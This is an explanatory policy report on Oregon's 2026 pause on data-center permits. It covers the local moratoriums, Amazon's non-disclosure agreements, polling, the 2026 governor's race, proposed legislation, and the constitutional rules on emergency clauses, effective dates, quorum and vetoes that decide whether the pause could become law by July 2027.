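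Food & Water Watch makes much of the environmental case for a moratorium in *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium*. It argues that data centers use unsustainable amounts of power and water, have already driven up utility bills, and have worsened nitrate pollution in Morrow County's groundwater.

The nitrate argument fits the permit pause best, because DEQ's water permits regulate what a data center does with its wastewater. But Food & Water Watch attributes the pollution to fertilizer and industrial wastewater, and says data centers have made it worse. Stopping new data centers might keep the problem from growing but would not clean up the groundwater.

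The argument about utility bills has less to do with the permits, since the POWER Act, rather than DEQ, governs electricity prices. Still, new campuses would increase demand for power, so a pause could give utilities and regulators more time to prepare.

Kotek's argument for the pause is mostly about who pays for data center growth. The Oregon Governor's Office presented the September order as part of an effort to keep that growth from shifting water, power and infrastructure costs onto Oregonians. In August she had supported a pause "until we can get this right", as quoted in Daily Tidings' *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses*.

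Umatilla is an awkward example for her because developers there are expected to pay for water infrastructure and already cover most of the cost of a police station. Statewide, though, the property tax breaks cost at least $450 million a year, far more than the sums at stake in Umatilla. A small city can gain a lot from a data center campus even if the state gives up too much to attract it.

### Hillsboro and North Plains

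Hillsboro, west of Portland, has 35 data centers, more than any other city in Oregon, according to figures cited in OPB's *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (2026). At least seven more sites were under construction or going through permitting when the city council voted for its 120-day moratorium on 27 July. Residents had learned in the spring that technology companies had secured decades' worth of property tax breaks there.

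The moratorium also covers battery energy storage facilities, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026). The 120 days, counted from the vote, ended on 24 November unless the council extended them. OPB reported in October that city officials had embraced the push to slow and regulate data centers, while officials in eastern Oregon were trying to restart permitting.

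Hillsboro's position shows that a city can benefit from data centers and still want a pause. But Hillsboro's council was deciding only for its own land, after hearing from residents, so its position does not settle whether the state should impose a pause everywhere. Umatilla's council reached the opposite conclusion, and Kotek overrode that decision in her letter.

North Plains, another Oregon city, may go further than Hillsboro. It had considered setting aside 100 acres for data centers to raise tax revenue, but dropped the idea after residents strongly opposed a major expansion of the city's growth boundary. Its council has since voted unanimously to start work on a permanent ban, Megaw reported. The city must still hold public hearings and change its land-use code.

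### Amazon's non-disclosure agreements

Both petitioners have non-disclosure agreements. In an announcement on 17 November, six days after the petition, Oregon Rural Action identified seven other local governments that had signed one with Amazon. The agreements renew automatically every three years, according to OPB.

The group also pointed to a 2017 email in which an Amazon representative declined to give Hermiston's city manager, Byron Smith, wastewater data unless the city signed an agreement. Becky Davison, a Hermiston resident, said in the group's press release that Amazon was using the agreements to hide how much water its data centers use and how contaminated their wastewater is.

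The agreements do not prove that any official acted improperly or that Umatilla's estimates are wrong. Companies often ask for confidentiality while negotiating over a site, and a city that refuses may lose the project. The Hermiston email is harder to defend on those grounds, because a city needs to know what is in the wastewater it agrees to take, and residents have good reason to want to know too.

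The non-disclosure agreement affects the dispute over the pause mainly through public trust. Umatilla's officials are asking the public to accept their account of what the city stands to lose, but the agreement limits what they can disclose about the company likely to be involved. Amazon did not respond to OPB's request for comment on the announcement. It has committed to stop using non-disclosure agreements, OPB reported, but existing ones can still bind officials for years.

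### What voters told pollsters

The most detailed poll is the *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) by the polling firm DHM Research, which surveyed 600 registered voters by phone and text message from 23 to 28 July 2026. The firm asked whether they supported or opposed several policies, including "Place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction". The halt was supported by 66% and opposed by 25%, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, and 49% of all respondents supported it strongly.

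In the same survey, 71% of respondents had a negative impression of data centers, and 73% opposed tax breaks to attract AI data centers. Large majorities of Democrats, Republicans and voters with no party affiliation supported the halt, according to DHM Research's summary.

OPB commissioned its own poll in the autumn, also from DHM. On 13 October, OPB reported that nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban on data centers and more than 70% opposed having one built near their home. These results almost certainly come from the September survey that OPB (2026) described two weeks earlier, which had 915 respondents and a margin of error of 3.24 points. If so, support for a halt barely changed between July and September.

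The polls are good evidence that most Oregonians want the state to slow data centers down. They are weaker evidence of support for Kotek's letter, because DHM interviewed people before she wrote it. The July question also covered only AI data centers and did not mention how long the halt would last, the jobs that might be lost, or whether a governor should order it without the Legislature. VanderHart (2026), in *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*, described the result as support for temporarily blocking data centers that assist artificial intelligence, but some later accounts have been less precise.

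A statewide poll is also a poor measure of opinion in Umatilla. Only 31% of DHM's July sample, or about 186 people, lived outside the Portland area and the Willamette Valley, and very few of them can have come from the two counties where Amazon has most of its campuses.

### The governor's race

Kotek wrote the letter during a close re-election campaign against Republican state Senator Christine Drazan. In August, the two held similar views on data centers. Kotek backed local pauses. Drazan expressed concern about the yearly tax breaks but did not expressly call for their repeal, and neither candidate proposed a statewide solution, Daily Tidings reported. By the end of the month, the backlash was becoming an issue for voters of both parties, according to *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (Nanguneri, 2026).

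*Why data centers are suddenly in the middle of Oregon governor's race* (Dake and VanderHart, 2026) reports that both candidates for governor, Kotek and Drazan, came out for a moratorium within hours of each other in the second week of September. They then argued mainly about each other's records, each accusing the other of not having done more to crack down on data centers. Drazan repeatedly attacked Kotek for supporting tax breaks for the industry.

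OPB's September poll showed a statistical tie, with Drazan at 47% and Kotek at 46% after undecided voters said which way they leaned. More respondents had a favorable view of Drazan (45%) than of Kotek (38%).

The public record does not show whether the election influenced Kotek's decision to pause the permits. The timing and the polls are consistent with a bid for votes. But she did not announce the letter, which became public on the day of her last debate with Drazan, and for more than two months she had declined the Oregon Capital Chronicle's requests to discuss data centers.

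Both major-party candidates for governor in the 3 November election supported a moratorium, though Drazan's support does not mean that she approved of imposing one through DEQ.

The clearest election result on data centers came from Washington County, which includes Hillsboro. *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co* (Brannan, 2026) reports that candidates who had promised to rein in the industry won a landslide of victories there. One of them, Myrna Muñoz, will represent Hillsboro in the state Senate. All five winners Brannan interviewed planned to rein in data centers. The group's main goal at the state level is a three-year moratorium.

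Sam Diaz, who runs 1000 Friends of Oregon and helps lead the coalition against data centers, said the wins showed that Oregon was "hungry for a new direction". He may be reading too much into one county. The winners also ran on the cost of living, which many of them connect to data centers, so it is hard to tell how much each issue contributed to the wins. Washington County's voters also live far from the cities that expect to lose money from the pause.

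## Have legislators moved to codify, limit or reverse the pause?

As of early December 2026, the Oregon Legislature had passed nothing that confirms, limits or ends the permit pause. LegiScan's *Oregon Legislature*, an online record of bills, lists the last regular session, held in early 2026, as adjourned. The next one opens in January 2027. Legislators have drafted or backed plans mostly about taxes, secrecy and energy, and a smaller group wants a three-year moratorium. Kotek has promised a bill but had not released it by late November.

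None of the proposals in news reports would write the October letter into law, for example by authorizing DEQ to hold data center applications until a certain date. The three-year moratorium would go further than the letter, and most of the other plans would let companies keep building under stricter terms.

### The pause lawmakers already passed

The Legislature has enacted one pause on data centers, but it applies to tax breaks, not permits. Early in 2026, Kotek backed House Bill 4084, which would lengthen the property tax exemption in the state's enterprise zones from five years to ten. The exemption covers new investments by businesses that set up in a zone and hire locally. On 2 March, Representative Nancy Nathanson, a Eugene Democrat, proposed excluding new data centers from the longer exemption for at least a year, according to the Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded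 tax benefits for data centers* (2026). She mainly wanted to wait for the governor's Advisory Committee, which had met only once.

Kotek's office supported the change because it would "address immediate concerns", according to an OPB story reposted by Community Plus. The Legislature approved the bill by a wide margin the same week.

Accounts differ about the scope of the final law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026) says new data centers have been unable to use the enterprise zone program at all since 5 June. Oregon Today News' *Oregon Legislature approves one-year moratorium on key data center tax break* (2026) describes a pause for places like Hillsboro and says data centers elsewhere can still get new tax breaks. Both may be right, since Oregon has several property tax programs and the law pauses only one.

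Standard enterprise zones saved data centers $85 million this year, according to the story on Community Plus. That is less than a fifth of the $450 million cost of all the property tax breaks.

Nathanson wanted the tax pause for much the same reason Kotek later wanted the permit pause. Both wanted to wait until the Advisory Committee had reported and the 2027 Legislature could act. The tax pause lasts until 90 days after the 2027 session ends, which could be fall 2027 or later, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. That gives lawmakers some time between passing a new law and the end of the tax pause, but Kotek's pause ends on 1 July whether or not they have passed one.

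Senator Jeff Golden, an Ashland Democrat, tried unsuccessfully in March to go further and make data centers ineligible for all of the state's property tax incentives. By August he called it "a mild proposal that was treated as radical six months ago", and he thought attitudes in the Legislature had since changed dramatically.

### The three-year moratorium proposal

Golden is one of four Democratic lawmakers who plan to propose a three-year moratorium in 2027. The others are Senator Courtney Neron Misslin of Wilsonville and Representatives Lesly Muñoz of Woodburn and Farrah Chaichi of Beaverton, according to *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (Baumhardt, 2026). Two Democratic candidates joined them. Tammy Carpenter, who issued the news release on 3 August, was running for a House seat in Beaverton, and Myrna Muñoz, Lesly's sister, was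 running for the Senate in Hillsboro. Both won in November.

The sponsors' reasons include demand for energy and water, loss of farmland, unfair tax treatment and the industry's secrecy. The Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, some conservation groups and some farm owners support the plan, which its backers call the Responsible Data Center Development Act.

News reports and campaign pages give the moratorium's length but few of its other terms. They mention no size threshold in megawatts, although the word "large" in Baumhardt's headline implies there will be one. Baumhardt describes a one-year moratorium in New York that starts at 20 megawatts, while the New York governor's executive order starts at 50. The average permitted site in Oregon has 162 megawatts of backup generators, so either threshold would probably cover a typical campus, and the choice would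 matter mostly for smaller sites.

The sponsors will also have to define a data center. The consultancy ECONorthwest told a House committee in September that Oregon had an estimated 144, but warned that the count was uncertain because the term is loosely defined, States Newsroom reported. A hospital's server building and an Amazon campus both store and process data, but lawmakers presumably want to stop only the Amazon campus.

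It is also unclear whether the moratorium would cover expansions. Baumhardt refers to "new" data centers, whereas Food & Water Watch asked for a moratorium on "new and expanding large-scale data centers". If it covered only new sites, Amazon could keep adding buildings to its eastern Oregon campuses. Kotek's letter covers expansions, so such a statute would be weaker than the current pause in this respect, though it would last four times as long.

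None of these accounts mentions exemptions, such as one for a company that already holds its permits or has started building. They also don't explain whether the law would stop local governments from approving projects, stop DEQ from issuing permits, or ban construction outright.

During the three years, the state would study the industry and write rules for it. A moratorium that began in mid-2027 would end in mid-2030. Columbia Riverkeeper's *Take Action*, a form letter for constituents to send to legislators, asks for time "to responsibly assess the burden" of more data centers before the state allows them. The letter names no agency to do this work and sets no deadline, which is a weakness because three years is a long time to stop an industry without assigning anyone the study meant to justify it.

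At the September rally, Emily Waldron of the Data Center Defiance Coalition gave a better reason for a long pause. She said rural communities have not been able to update their codes to deal with so many data centers, and "only the state can give us enough time". A small county with a few planners may well need more than nine months to draft new zoning rules, hold hearings and adopt them. But this argument supports giving time to the places that want it, and Umatilla's officials have not asked the state to pause projects they approve.

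Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, responded for the industry. Boender said a moratorium would signal that Oregon was "closed for business", and not only for data centers, according to the News-Register's *Lawmakers propose moratorium on large data centers in Oregon* (2026).

The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026) reports that some data center skeptics have a different worry, which they have shared only in private. They fear that a three-year ban or very strict rules would send companies to states that let data centers run on coal and natural gas. That would be worse for the climate, and Oregon would have no say in how companies built there.

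This is probably the most serious objection to the proposal, and it applies more to a three-year halt than to a nine-month one, which a company can wait out. Companies would have plenty of other places to go. Baumhardt reported that fifteen other states had proposed moratoriums in the year before August, but only New York's had passed. The objection is weaker if Oregon's own utilities would have to burn more gas to serve new campuses, which is possible because demand in the region is growing faster than supply.

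### Does the moratorium have the votes?

Legislators have probably not yet moved to codify, limit or reverse the pause. The Portland Focal reported on 29 November that the three-year moratorium "appears to have little traction" and placed its supporters on the left flank of the Democratic Party. The article gives no vote count and names no source for that assessment, so it is fairly weak evidence. Still, the six original supporters are a small share of the Legislature's 90 members.

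The election helped the proposal somewhat because Carpenter and Myrna Muñoz, who campaigned on it, can now vote for it. Both beat incumbent or establishment candidates in the May primaries, largely because they opposed data centers, which gives other Democrats in Washington County a reason to take the issue seriously. But some of the five Washington County winners who told Brannan they back the moratorium may hold local offices and therefore have no vote in the Legislature.

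ECONorthwest expects the data center industry to grow fastest in western Oregon over the next few years, although eastern Oregon now has nearly twice as many data centers. If that is right, more legislators from the populous western side of the state will hear from residents near proposed sites. Those legislators could disagree about what to do, since a suburban legislator might be satisfied with a law that keeps data centers away from farmland and neighborhoods but still allows them in Boardman.

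Two-thirds of poll respondents support a temporary halt, but that may not produce the same level of support for this plan in a vote. Pollsters did not ask about a three-year halt, and a legislator can tell voters that ending the tax breaks responded to the same anger.

### What Kotek wants from the Legislature

Kotek has asked for a moratorium but has not endorsed this one. She told the September rally that "the Legislature needs to step up next year", KLCC reported. She said the moratorium should last until Oregon could be sure that any data center development was "done on our terms". According to States Newsroom, she did not back a moratorium as long and broad as the organizers wanted.

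As described so far, Kotek's promised bill would regulate data centers. In August she told the TV station KOIN that it would address energy use, water consumption and labor standards. Her spokesman, Luke Harkins, said these were "only a few areas" and that more would follow once the Advisory Committee had finished, Nanguneri reported. Three months later, The Portland Focal listed the bill's topics as water, energy use, sources of electricity and transparency. That list, which may be incomplete, does not include labor standards or a moratorium.

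A bill without a moratorium would not necessarily contradict what she said in September. If she wants data centers to wait only until Oregon has set its terms, and her bill sets them quickly, she may think the permit pause is enough until then, without a separate ban. That would also fit her October letter, in which she wrote of making room for reforms rather than for a longer halt.

The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026) reported that Kotek had asked lawmakers for a bill within 60 days of the start of the session, which would mean March, but that some expected to need much longer. The 60-day request appears only in The Portland Focal's two November articles, so it deserves some caution.

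Kotek has done little to help legislators meet that timetable. In November her staff met them online to discuss data center bills but gave no specifics about her own, according to unnamed people who knew about the conversation. She has also taken no position on the legislators' plans. Lawmakers are therefore writing bills without knowing what she would sign, which gives them some reason to wait for hers.

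### The Advisory Committee

Kotek has repeatedly cited her Advisory Committee as the reason to wait, and the committee is late. She announced the seven-member committee on 20 January 2026, with a report due by October (Samayoa, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Kotek to create statewide data center advisory committee*). In early August the committee still expected a draft in mid-September, public comments on 23 September and a final report in October. By 8 September it planned to issue only a preliminary document that week and to send Kotek its recommendations by the end of the year. Asked about the delay, Harkins said that Kotek "has always said that the state needs to get this right".

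If the committee keeps to the new date, legislators will receive its advice only weeks before the session opens. Kotek will have just as little time to turn that advice into a bill, unless her staff are already drafting one based on the members' public comments.

In August, Margaret Hoffmann, co-chair of Kotek's data center advisory committee, said the committee would not recommend any moratorium, according to States Newsroom's *Kotek data center advisors say no moratoriums, call for more state-local partnership* (2026). "That was not our charge," she said. Kotek had asked how Oregon should pursue this kind of economic development while taking care of its natural resources, and Hoffmann said the question did not include whether to stop.

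Supporters of a moratorium can fairly say that the committee did not reject the idea, because it never considered it, but the committee's report does not help them much. The report also leaves Kotek in a slightly awkward position, because she paused permits partly to review the committee's recommendations, which did not call for any pause.

The members largely agreed that the state should require companies and local governments to disclose more about tax savings and water and energy use, and Hoffmann suggested a public database. They also wanted to use the boom to pay for energy infrastructure, and they discussed requiring developers to build large battery storage or clean power projects that would serve local people as well as the data centers.

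Committee members dismissed data centers' water demand as a non-issue, because many data centers recycle their water and use much less on average than most large irrigated farms. States Newsroom pointed out that the members did not discuss the polluted groundwater in northeast Oregon, or The Dalles, where Google's data centers take nearly 40% of the city's water. A statewide average is not very informative for a city in that position. The committee's argument is also about how much water data centers take in, while DEQ's permits govern what they discharge, so it has little bearing on whether the pause on water permits makes sense.

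The account of the August discussion does not mention diesel exhaust either. If the final recommendations also leave it out, they will offer little guidance on the air permits that Kotek's pause mainly relies on.

The members did seem persuaded that data centers help rural economies. Prineville's city manager, Steve Forrester, told them that unemployment there was 20% after the timber mills closed in the 1990s and 6% after Facebook's data centers began arriving in 2010. Much else changed over that period, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from data centers. Officials from Blue Mountain Community College gave more direct evidence, saying that technology companies were hiring students from trade programs before they graduated.

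One of the seven members is Dan Dorran, a commissioner in Umatilla County, which is asking a court to lift Kotek's permit pause. He gives the eastern counties a voice in the data center recommendations Kotek will receive.

### Plans to tax and regulate the industry

More than a dozen legislators, mostly Democrats, have drafted or supported plans to restrict data centers. Representative Willy Chotzen, a Portland Democrat, is coordinating the proposals in the House and says voters "want us to take bold action." News reports name few sponsors for individual proposals.

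| Proposal | Legislator named in reports | Reported support or resistance |
|---|---|---|
| End local property tax breaks for data centers | Golden, in his failed March 2026 proposal | Lawmakers largely agree |
| Tax equipment purchases, or energy and water use | Lamar Wise, whose own plan seems to include new taxes | Not reported |
| Require companies to disclose water and power use | None | The industry has signaled it can accept this, and the Advisory Committee favors disclosure |
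| Ban non-disclosure agreements with local governments | None | Amazon has committed to stop using them |
| Require clean energy | None | The Advisory Committee discussed having developers build clean power |
| Replace diesel backup generators with long-duration batteries | None | The Advisory Committee discussed having developers build battery storage |
| Expand fees that pay for home efficiency and rooftop solar | None | Not reported |

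Ending the tax breaks and requiring disclosure look the most likely to pass, since lawmakers mostly agree on ending the breaks and companies have stopped resisting disclosure. Wise, another Portland Democrat, wants to go well beyond ending the breaks and "tax the crap out of data centers", as quoted in The Portland Focal. Oregon has no sales tax, so a tax on equipment purchases would remove one of the state's main attractions for companies that spend billions on servers.

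The proposal on non-disclosure agreements could be narrow. One of The Portland Focal's articles describes a ban on agreements between data centers and local governments, and the other describes an end to them for projects in the planning stage. Under the narrower version, agreements that Umatilla and other governments have already signed might continue to hide information about existing campuses.

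The battery proposal is most closely connected to the permit pause. Requiring batteries at all new sites would reduce the pollution that DEQ regulates, but it might also remove the need for the air permit that now lets the state hold up construction.

The requirement would be expensive. A company would need almost 3,900 megawatt-hours of storage to replace the generators at an average campus during a one-day blackout, and data center batteries now last only about ten minutes. Companies are likely to call such a mandate unrealistic, at least for long blackouts, and lawmakers might settle for cleaner engines with pollution controls, which DEQ already encourages.

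The Legislature could pass all of these measures without a pause, applying the new terms to later projects while DEQ kept issuing permits. The best argument for pausing permits in the meantime is that a company with a permit and a signed tax deal may be able to keep the old terms for years. The argument is strongest for tax breaks, which can last 15 years, and for generators, which a company is unlikely to replace soon after buying them. It is weak for disclosure, which lawmakers could also require of existing data centers.

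### Legislators who might want the pause lifted

The plans described in The Portland Focal's November articles would all put new limits or costs on data centers, and none would lift the permit pause. Reported opposition to the pause has come mainly from Amazon and local officials. Individual legislators may have privately complained to Kotek or asked for legal advice.

Legislators who oppose the pause have little reason to write a bill reversing it. The pause expires on 1 July, so a reversal would save data centers a few months at most, and Kotek could veto the bill. A court might act sooner. Opponents could do more by blocking or delaying a statutory moratorium, because if nothing passes, DEQ will resume deciding applications in July unless Kotek extends the pause.

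Republicans would also find it awkward to attack the policy itself, since Drazan, their candidate for governor, supported a moratorium. They could more easily argue that a decision of this size belonged to the Legislature. Some Democrats who support a moratorium might agree.

The House Interim Climate, Energy, and Environment Committee held this fall's main legislative hearing on data centers on 8 September, a month before the letter. The hearing covered taxes, energy, water and how agencies oversee the facilities. Members therefore have some background, but they could not ask about the pause, which did not yet exist.

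Agencies must send new rules to the Legislature's lawyers, who can review whether a rule exceeds the agency's authority. DEQ chose not to adopt the pause as a rule, so the pause has also bypassed this routine check. A legislator who doubts DEQ's authority for the pause has to raise the question some other way.

Lawmakers will have an opportunity in the 2027 session, when they write DEQ's two-year budget. In November 2025, they questioned the department about slow air permits. They could now ask its director, Leah Feldon, how many data center applications are on hold, which statute lets her hold them, and whether she or Kotek made the decision.

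## What would it take to replace the pause with a law by July 2027?

To keep data center permits on hold by law after 1 July 2027, the Legislature would have to pass a bill with an emergency clause, which lets an act take effect at once, and Kotek would have to sign it before the pause ends. Without the clause, even a bill passed in March would probably not take effect until late September. Democrats have the votes to pass a bill with the clause without Republican support, but they need at least one Republican in each chamber to be present.

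### The calendar

Legislators' terms begin on the second Monday in January, according to Ballotpedia's *Article IV, Oregon Constitution*. In 2027 that is 11 January, but the session will probably open on 19 January, because recent long sessions have opened the day after the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday. The constitution limits an odd-year regular session to 160 calendar days, according to the Oregon Legislature. A session that opened on 19 January would have to end by 27 June, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to extend it for five days at a time.

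The later dates in this table assume that opening day and a session that uses all 160 days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2027 | Likely opening day |
| About 20 March | Kotek's reported 60-day target for a data center bill |
| 1 April | Last day the session could end for an act without an emergency clause to take effect by 1 July |
| 27 June | 160-day limit |
| 1 July | The permit pause ends, and the state's new two-year budget period begins |
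| 26 September | Earliest start for an act without an emergency clause |
| 1 January 2028 | Start of an act that names no date |

Lawmakers will have more than three months to spare if they meet the 60-day target that The Portland Focal reported, and four days if they use the whole session.

Oregon lawmakers have run out of time on a major bill before. In 2025, legislative leaders unveiled a transportation funding package with only weeks left in the session, and it failed to win enough support, according to OPB's *Julie Fahey is out as Oregon House speaker* (2026). Kotek later got a version passed in a special session. She could also call a special session on data centers, but if she waited until July, the pause would already have ended.

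### When an Oregon act takes effect

Under ORS 171.022, an act takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes unless the act provides otherwise. Justia's *Section 171.022* (2015) reprints the rule, and the Oregon State Bar's *2025 Oregon Legislation Highlights* (2025) applied the same date to acts from the last long session.

Lawmakers can write an earlier effective date into a bill, but the constitution limits how early it can be. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Oregon Constitution Article IV, § 28*, no act takes effect until 90 days "from the end of the session" that passed it, unless the act declares an emergency. Without an emergency clause, passing a bill early in the session won't make it take effect sooner unless the Legislature also adjourns early.

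Suppose the Legislature passes a moratorium on 15 June, Kotek signs it a week later and the session ends on 27 June. What happens next depends on a sentence or two at the end of the bill:

- With an emergency clause, the moratorium can begin when Kotek signs it, and there is no gap.
- If the bill asks for the earliest ordinary date, the moratorium begins on 26 September, 87 days after the pause ends.
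- If the bill names no date, the moratorium begins on 1 January 2028, after a gap of 184 days.

During a gap, DEQ would have no statutory reason to hold applications. DEQ works slowly, so an 87-day gap might not help a company whose application still needed a draft permit. But it could be enough for Amazon's project in Boardman, which already has a finished draft and public comments. Lawmakers could try to apply the moratorium to permits that DEQ issued during the gap, but a company that had started building would almost certainly sue.

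An emergency clause also protects an act from a referendum by petition, because opponents can force a statewide vote only on an act that takes effect 90 days or more after the session ends. They have those 90 days to file signatures equal to 4% of the votes cast for governor, which is at least 76,000 based on the count in OPB's *Election results 2026* (2026). The vote then takes place at the next general election, in November 2028, unless the Legislature orders an earlier one.

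A successful petition would delay the moratorium until December 2028, 30 days after voters approved it. The polls suggest that voters might well approve it, but companies would have had more than a year to obtain permits by then. For a company such as Amazon, a petition could therefore be worth paying for even if it expected to lose the vote.

The Legislature does not seem to need much of an emergency to declare one. In *Multnomah County v. Mittleman*, reprinted by Cetient, the Oregon Supreme Court described its 1903 ruling that courts could not review a legislative declaration of emergency. If that still holds, opponents could not defeat an emergency clause by arguing that data centers are no emergency, though they could fairly complain that the clause took away their right to petition for a vote.

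### Why the tax breaks need a separate bill

Critics of the 1903 ruling said it had "devitalized" the referendum, because lawmakers could now put an emergency clause in almost anything. Voters responded in 1910 with a constitutional amendment on tax laws. Under its present wording, from 1912, lawmakers "shall not declare an emergency in any act regulating taxation or exemption" (Article IX, section 1a, as published by the Oregon Legislature). The narrow exceptions include one for a catastrophic disaster such as an earthquake.

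The ban applies to an entire "act". A bill that extended the permit pause and also ended data centers' property tax exemptions would regulate a tax exemption, so it could not contain an emergency clause. The whole bill, including the extension, could not take effect until late September, and opponents could petition for a public vote on it.

In *State ex rel. Smith v. Kozer* (1927), the Oregon Supreme Court applied the ban on emergency clauses in tax acts to an act that "in plainest terms" regulated taxation. Acts that only partly concern tax have been more contentious. The plaintiffs in *Wieder v. Hoss* (1933) argued that the ban covered a whole act because one section exempted a commission's power plants and other property from tax. The issue arose again in 1999, in a case before Justice Gillette about an act on where to put a women's prison. A bill that expressly repealed tax exemptions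 for data centers would be easier to challenge under the ban than the prison act, whose main subject was not tax.

The obvious solution is to pass two bills, perhaps on the same day. One would extend the pause and declare an emergency, and the other would end the tax breaks and take effect in the fall. The political drawback is that a legislator who would accept a moratorium only in exchange for keeping some tax breaks, or the reverse, would have to trust colleagues to pass both.

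The 2026 law that paused one of the tax breaks, for example, took effect on 5 June, about three months after lawmakers approved it in early March. That tax-break pause ends 90 days after the 2027 session, just as a new tax law could first take effect, so there could be little or no gap between the two. Until then, companies could keep signing deals under the property tax programs that the 2026 law left open.

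The Oregon Constitution requires a majority of all members elected to each chamber to pass an ordinary bill, and three-fifths to pass a bill "for raising revenue" (FindLaw, *Oregon Constitution Art. IV § 25*, 2023). Voters approved the three-fifths requirement in May 1996 with about 55% of the vote (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Measure 25*).

A moratorium needs only a majority vote because it raises no revenue. A new tax on servers or electricity clearly needs a three-fifths vote. Ending a tax exemption is harder to classify, because it increases what companies pay without creating a tax, and most of the extra property tax would go to local governments. In 2018 voters rejected a measure that would have expressly extended the three-fifths rule to changes in exemptions, which suggests a majority is probably enough. Lawmakers could avoid the question by passing the change with three-fifths.

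A bill ending a tax exemption might not count as a bill to "raise revenue", but it still regulates an exemption, so it cannot declare an emergency no matter how many legislators vote for it.

### Votes, walkouts and the veto

Democrats won 39 of the 60 House seats in November. On election night they were on track for 19 of the 30 Senate seats, up from 18, according to OPB's *Oregon Democrats appear on track to expand supermajority in Legislature* (2026).

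| To do this | House votes | Senate votes | Democrats alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an ordinary bill, with or without an emergency clause | 31 | 16 | Enough, with 8 and 3 to spare |
| Pass a bill for raising revenue | 36 | 18 | Enough, with 3 and 1 to spare |
| Hold a session at all (quorum) | 40 present | 20 present | One short in each chamber |
| Override a veto with everyone present | 40 | 20 | One short in each chamber |

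Those margins help only if Democrats agree, and they may not agree on the three-year moratorium. The proposal has also lost a sponsor because Jeff Golden is leaving the Senate. Denise Krause, a Democrat, won the race to replace him.

Passing a law will depend heavily on the Legislature's new leaders. A House speaker can largely decide which bills advance, and in November House Democrats nominated Ben Bowman of Tigard to replace Julie Fahey in that job. Senate Democrats chose Anthony Broadman of Bend as caucus leader, the first from east of the Cascades since the 1980s, according to OPB's *Oregon Senate Democrats pick leaders as they head into long session* (2026). His stated priorities are the economy, affordability and safety. Central Oregon has data centers, so he may hear from local officials who want permits to resume as well as from residents who don't.

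Republicans cannot outvote a united Democratic caucus, but they can block a vote by walking out. In February 2026 all 12 Republican senators stayed away and denied the Senate its 20-member quorum, VanderHart (2026) reported. Walkouts in both chambers made Democrats miss a 25 February deadline on a bill to move the date of a transportation referendum, according to News From The States. A walkout could also delay a bill to extend the permit pause past its deadline.

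Since 2022 the constitution has barred legislators with 10 or more unexcused absences from seeking re-election. Three Republican senators could not run in 2026 because they had joined a six-week walkout in 2023, the Banks Post reported. But members with no other unexcused absences could walk out for the last nine days of the session and stop a vote without losing the right to run again.

A walkout is a weaker tactic than it was, because Democrats now need only one Republican in each chamber to attend. Republicans may not want to walk out over data centers anyway, because Drazan supports a moratorium. The bigger risk is a walkout over something else, which would stop every bill. This is a good reason to pass an extension well before June.

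Kotek won re-election with about 53% of the vote, so she will have veto power in 2027. She would presumably sign a short extension of her own policy, but perhaps not the three-year ban. The constitution also lets her veto only a bill's emergency clause, which would delay the start of a moratorium.

A bill to reverse the pause would face much worse odds. Even if every Republican voted for it, it would need 10 House Democrats and five Senate Democrats to pass, and 19 House Democrats and nine Senate Democrats to override a veto. It would also need an emergency clause, or the pause would expire before the bill took effect. The Legislature can avoid a veto by referring a bill to voters, but the vote would normally be in November 2028.

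### Budgets and limits on DEQ

Lawmakers have to pass a new two-year budget for DEQ that begins on the day the pause ends, but they cannot simply add a moratorium to it. Under Article IX, section 7 of the Oregon constitution, laws that fund salaries and other current expenses "shall contain provisions upon no other subject".

Lawmakers can decide how much money DEQ gets and what it can spend it on. They could pay for more permit writers to clear the backlog, or for a study of the combined diesel exhaust around Boardman and Umatilla. Cutting the money for data center permits would slow the permits but leave DEQ with the same legal duties and fewer people to carry them out, which could expose it to more lawsuits over delay. Lawmakers can also put instructions in the report that accompanies a budget bill. Agencies usually follow these instructions, but they are not law and could not override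 the permit statutes.

A separate bill on DEQ's powers would do more. Legislators who support the pause could authorize the department to hold a defined class of applications until a fixed date. Those who object to how Kotek imposed it could require DEQ to decide complete applications within a set time, or forbid it to suspend a whole class without first adopting a rule. This second kind of bill might attract some supporters of a moratorium, because the Legislature could still pass one. Any of these bills would need only an ordinary majority, and lawmakers could include an emergency clause because none would regulate taxation.

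### What each outcome would mean for a pending applicant

A company with an application at DEQ on 1 July could face any of four situations.

| Outcome | What happens to the application | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory moratorium | DEQ holds or returns it, unless the act exempts pending applications | The strongest basis for a continued halt |
| New standards without a ban | DEQ decides it, under the new standards if the act covers pending applications | Strong, though DEQ may need new rules |
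| No action, and the pause expires | DEQ decides it under existing law | Existing permit statutes |
| Renewed directive from Kotek | It stays on hold | The weakest, with the same problems as the current pause |

A statutory moratorium would settle most of the arguments about Kotek's authority, because the Legislature can change the permit laws and authorize their suspension. It would probably also make the Umatilla case moot. Companies could still bring constitutional claims, but these are hard to win against a temporary halt. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property that required compensation. A three-year ban would last four months longer, and the court warned that long moratoriums deserve closer scrutiny.

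New standards could burden an applicant more than a few months' delay would. If the law required pollution controls or long-lasting batteries at every site that didn't yet have a permit, Amazon might have to redesign its Boardman project and DEQ might have to write a new draft. If the law covered only applications filed after it took effect, companies would have a strong incentive to file before then. Lawmakers could prevent a rush by combining the standards with a short statutory pause while the Environmental Quality Commission wrote the detailed rules.

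If no bill passes and Kotek does nothing, DEQ will resume deciding applications on 1 July. It needs no new authority to do so, but applicants would have no guarantee of a permit or a quick decision.

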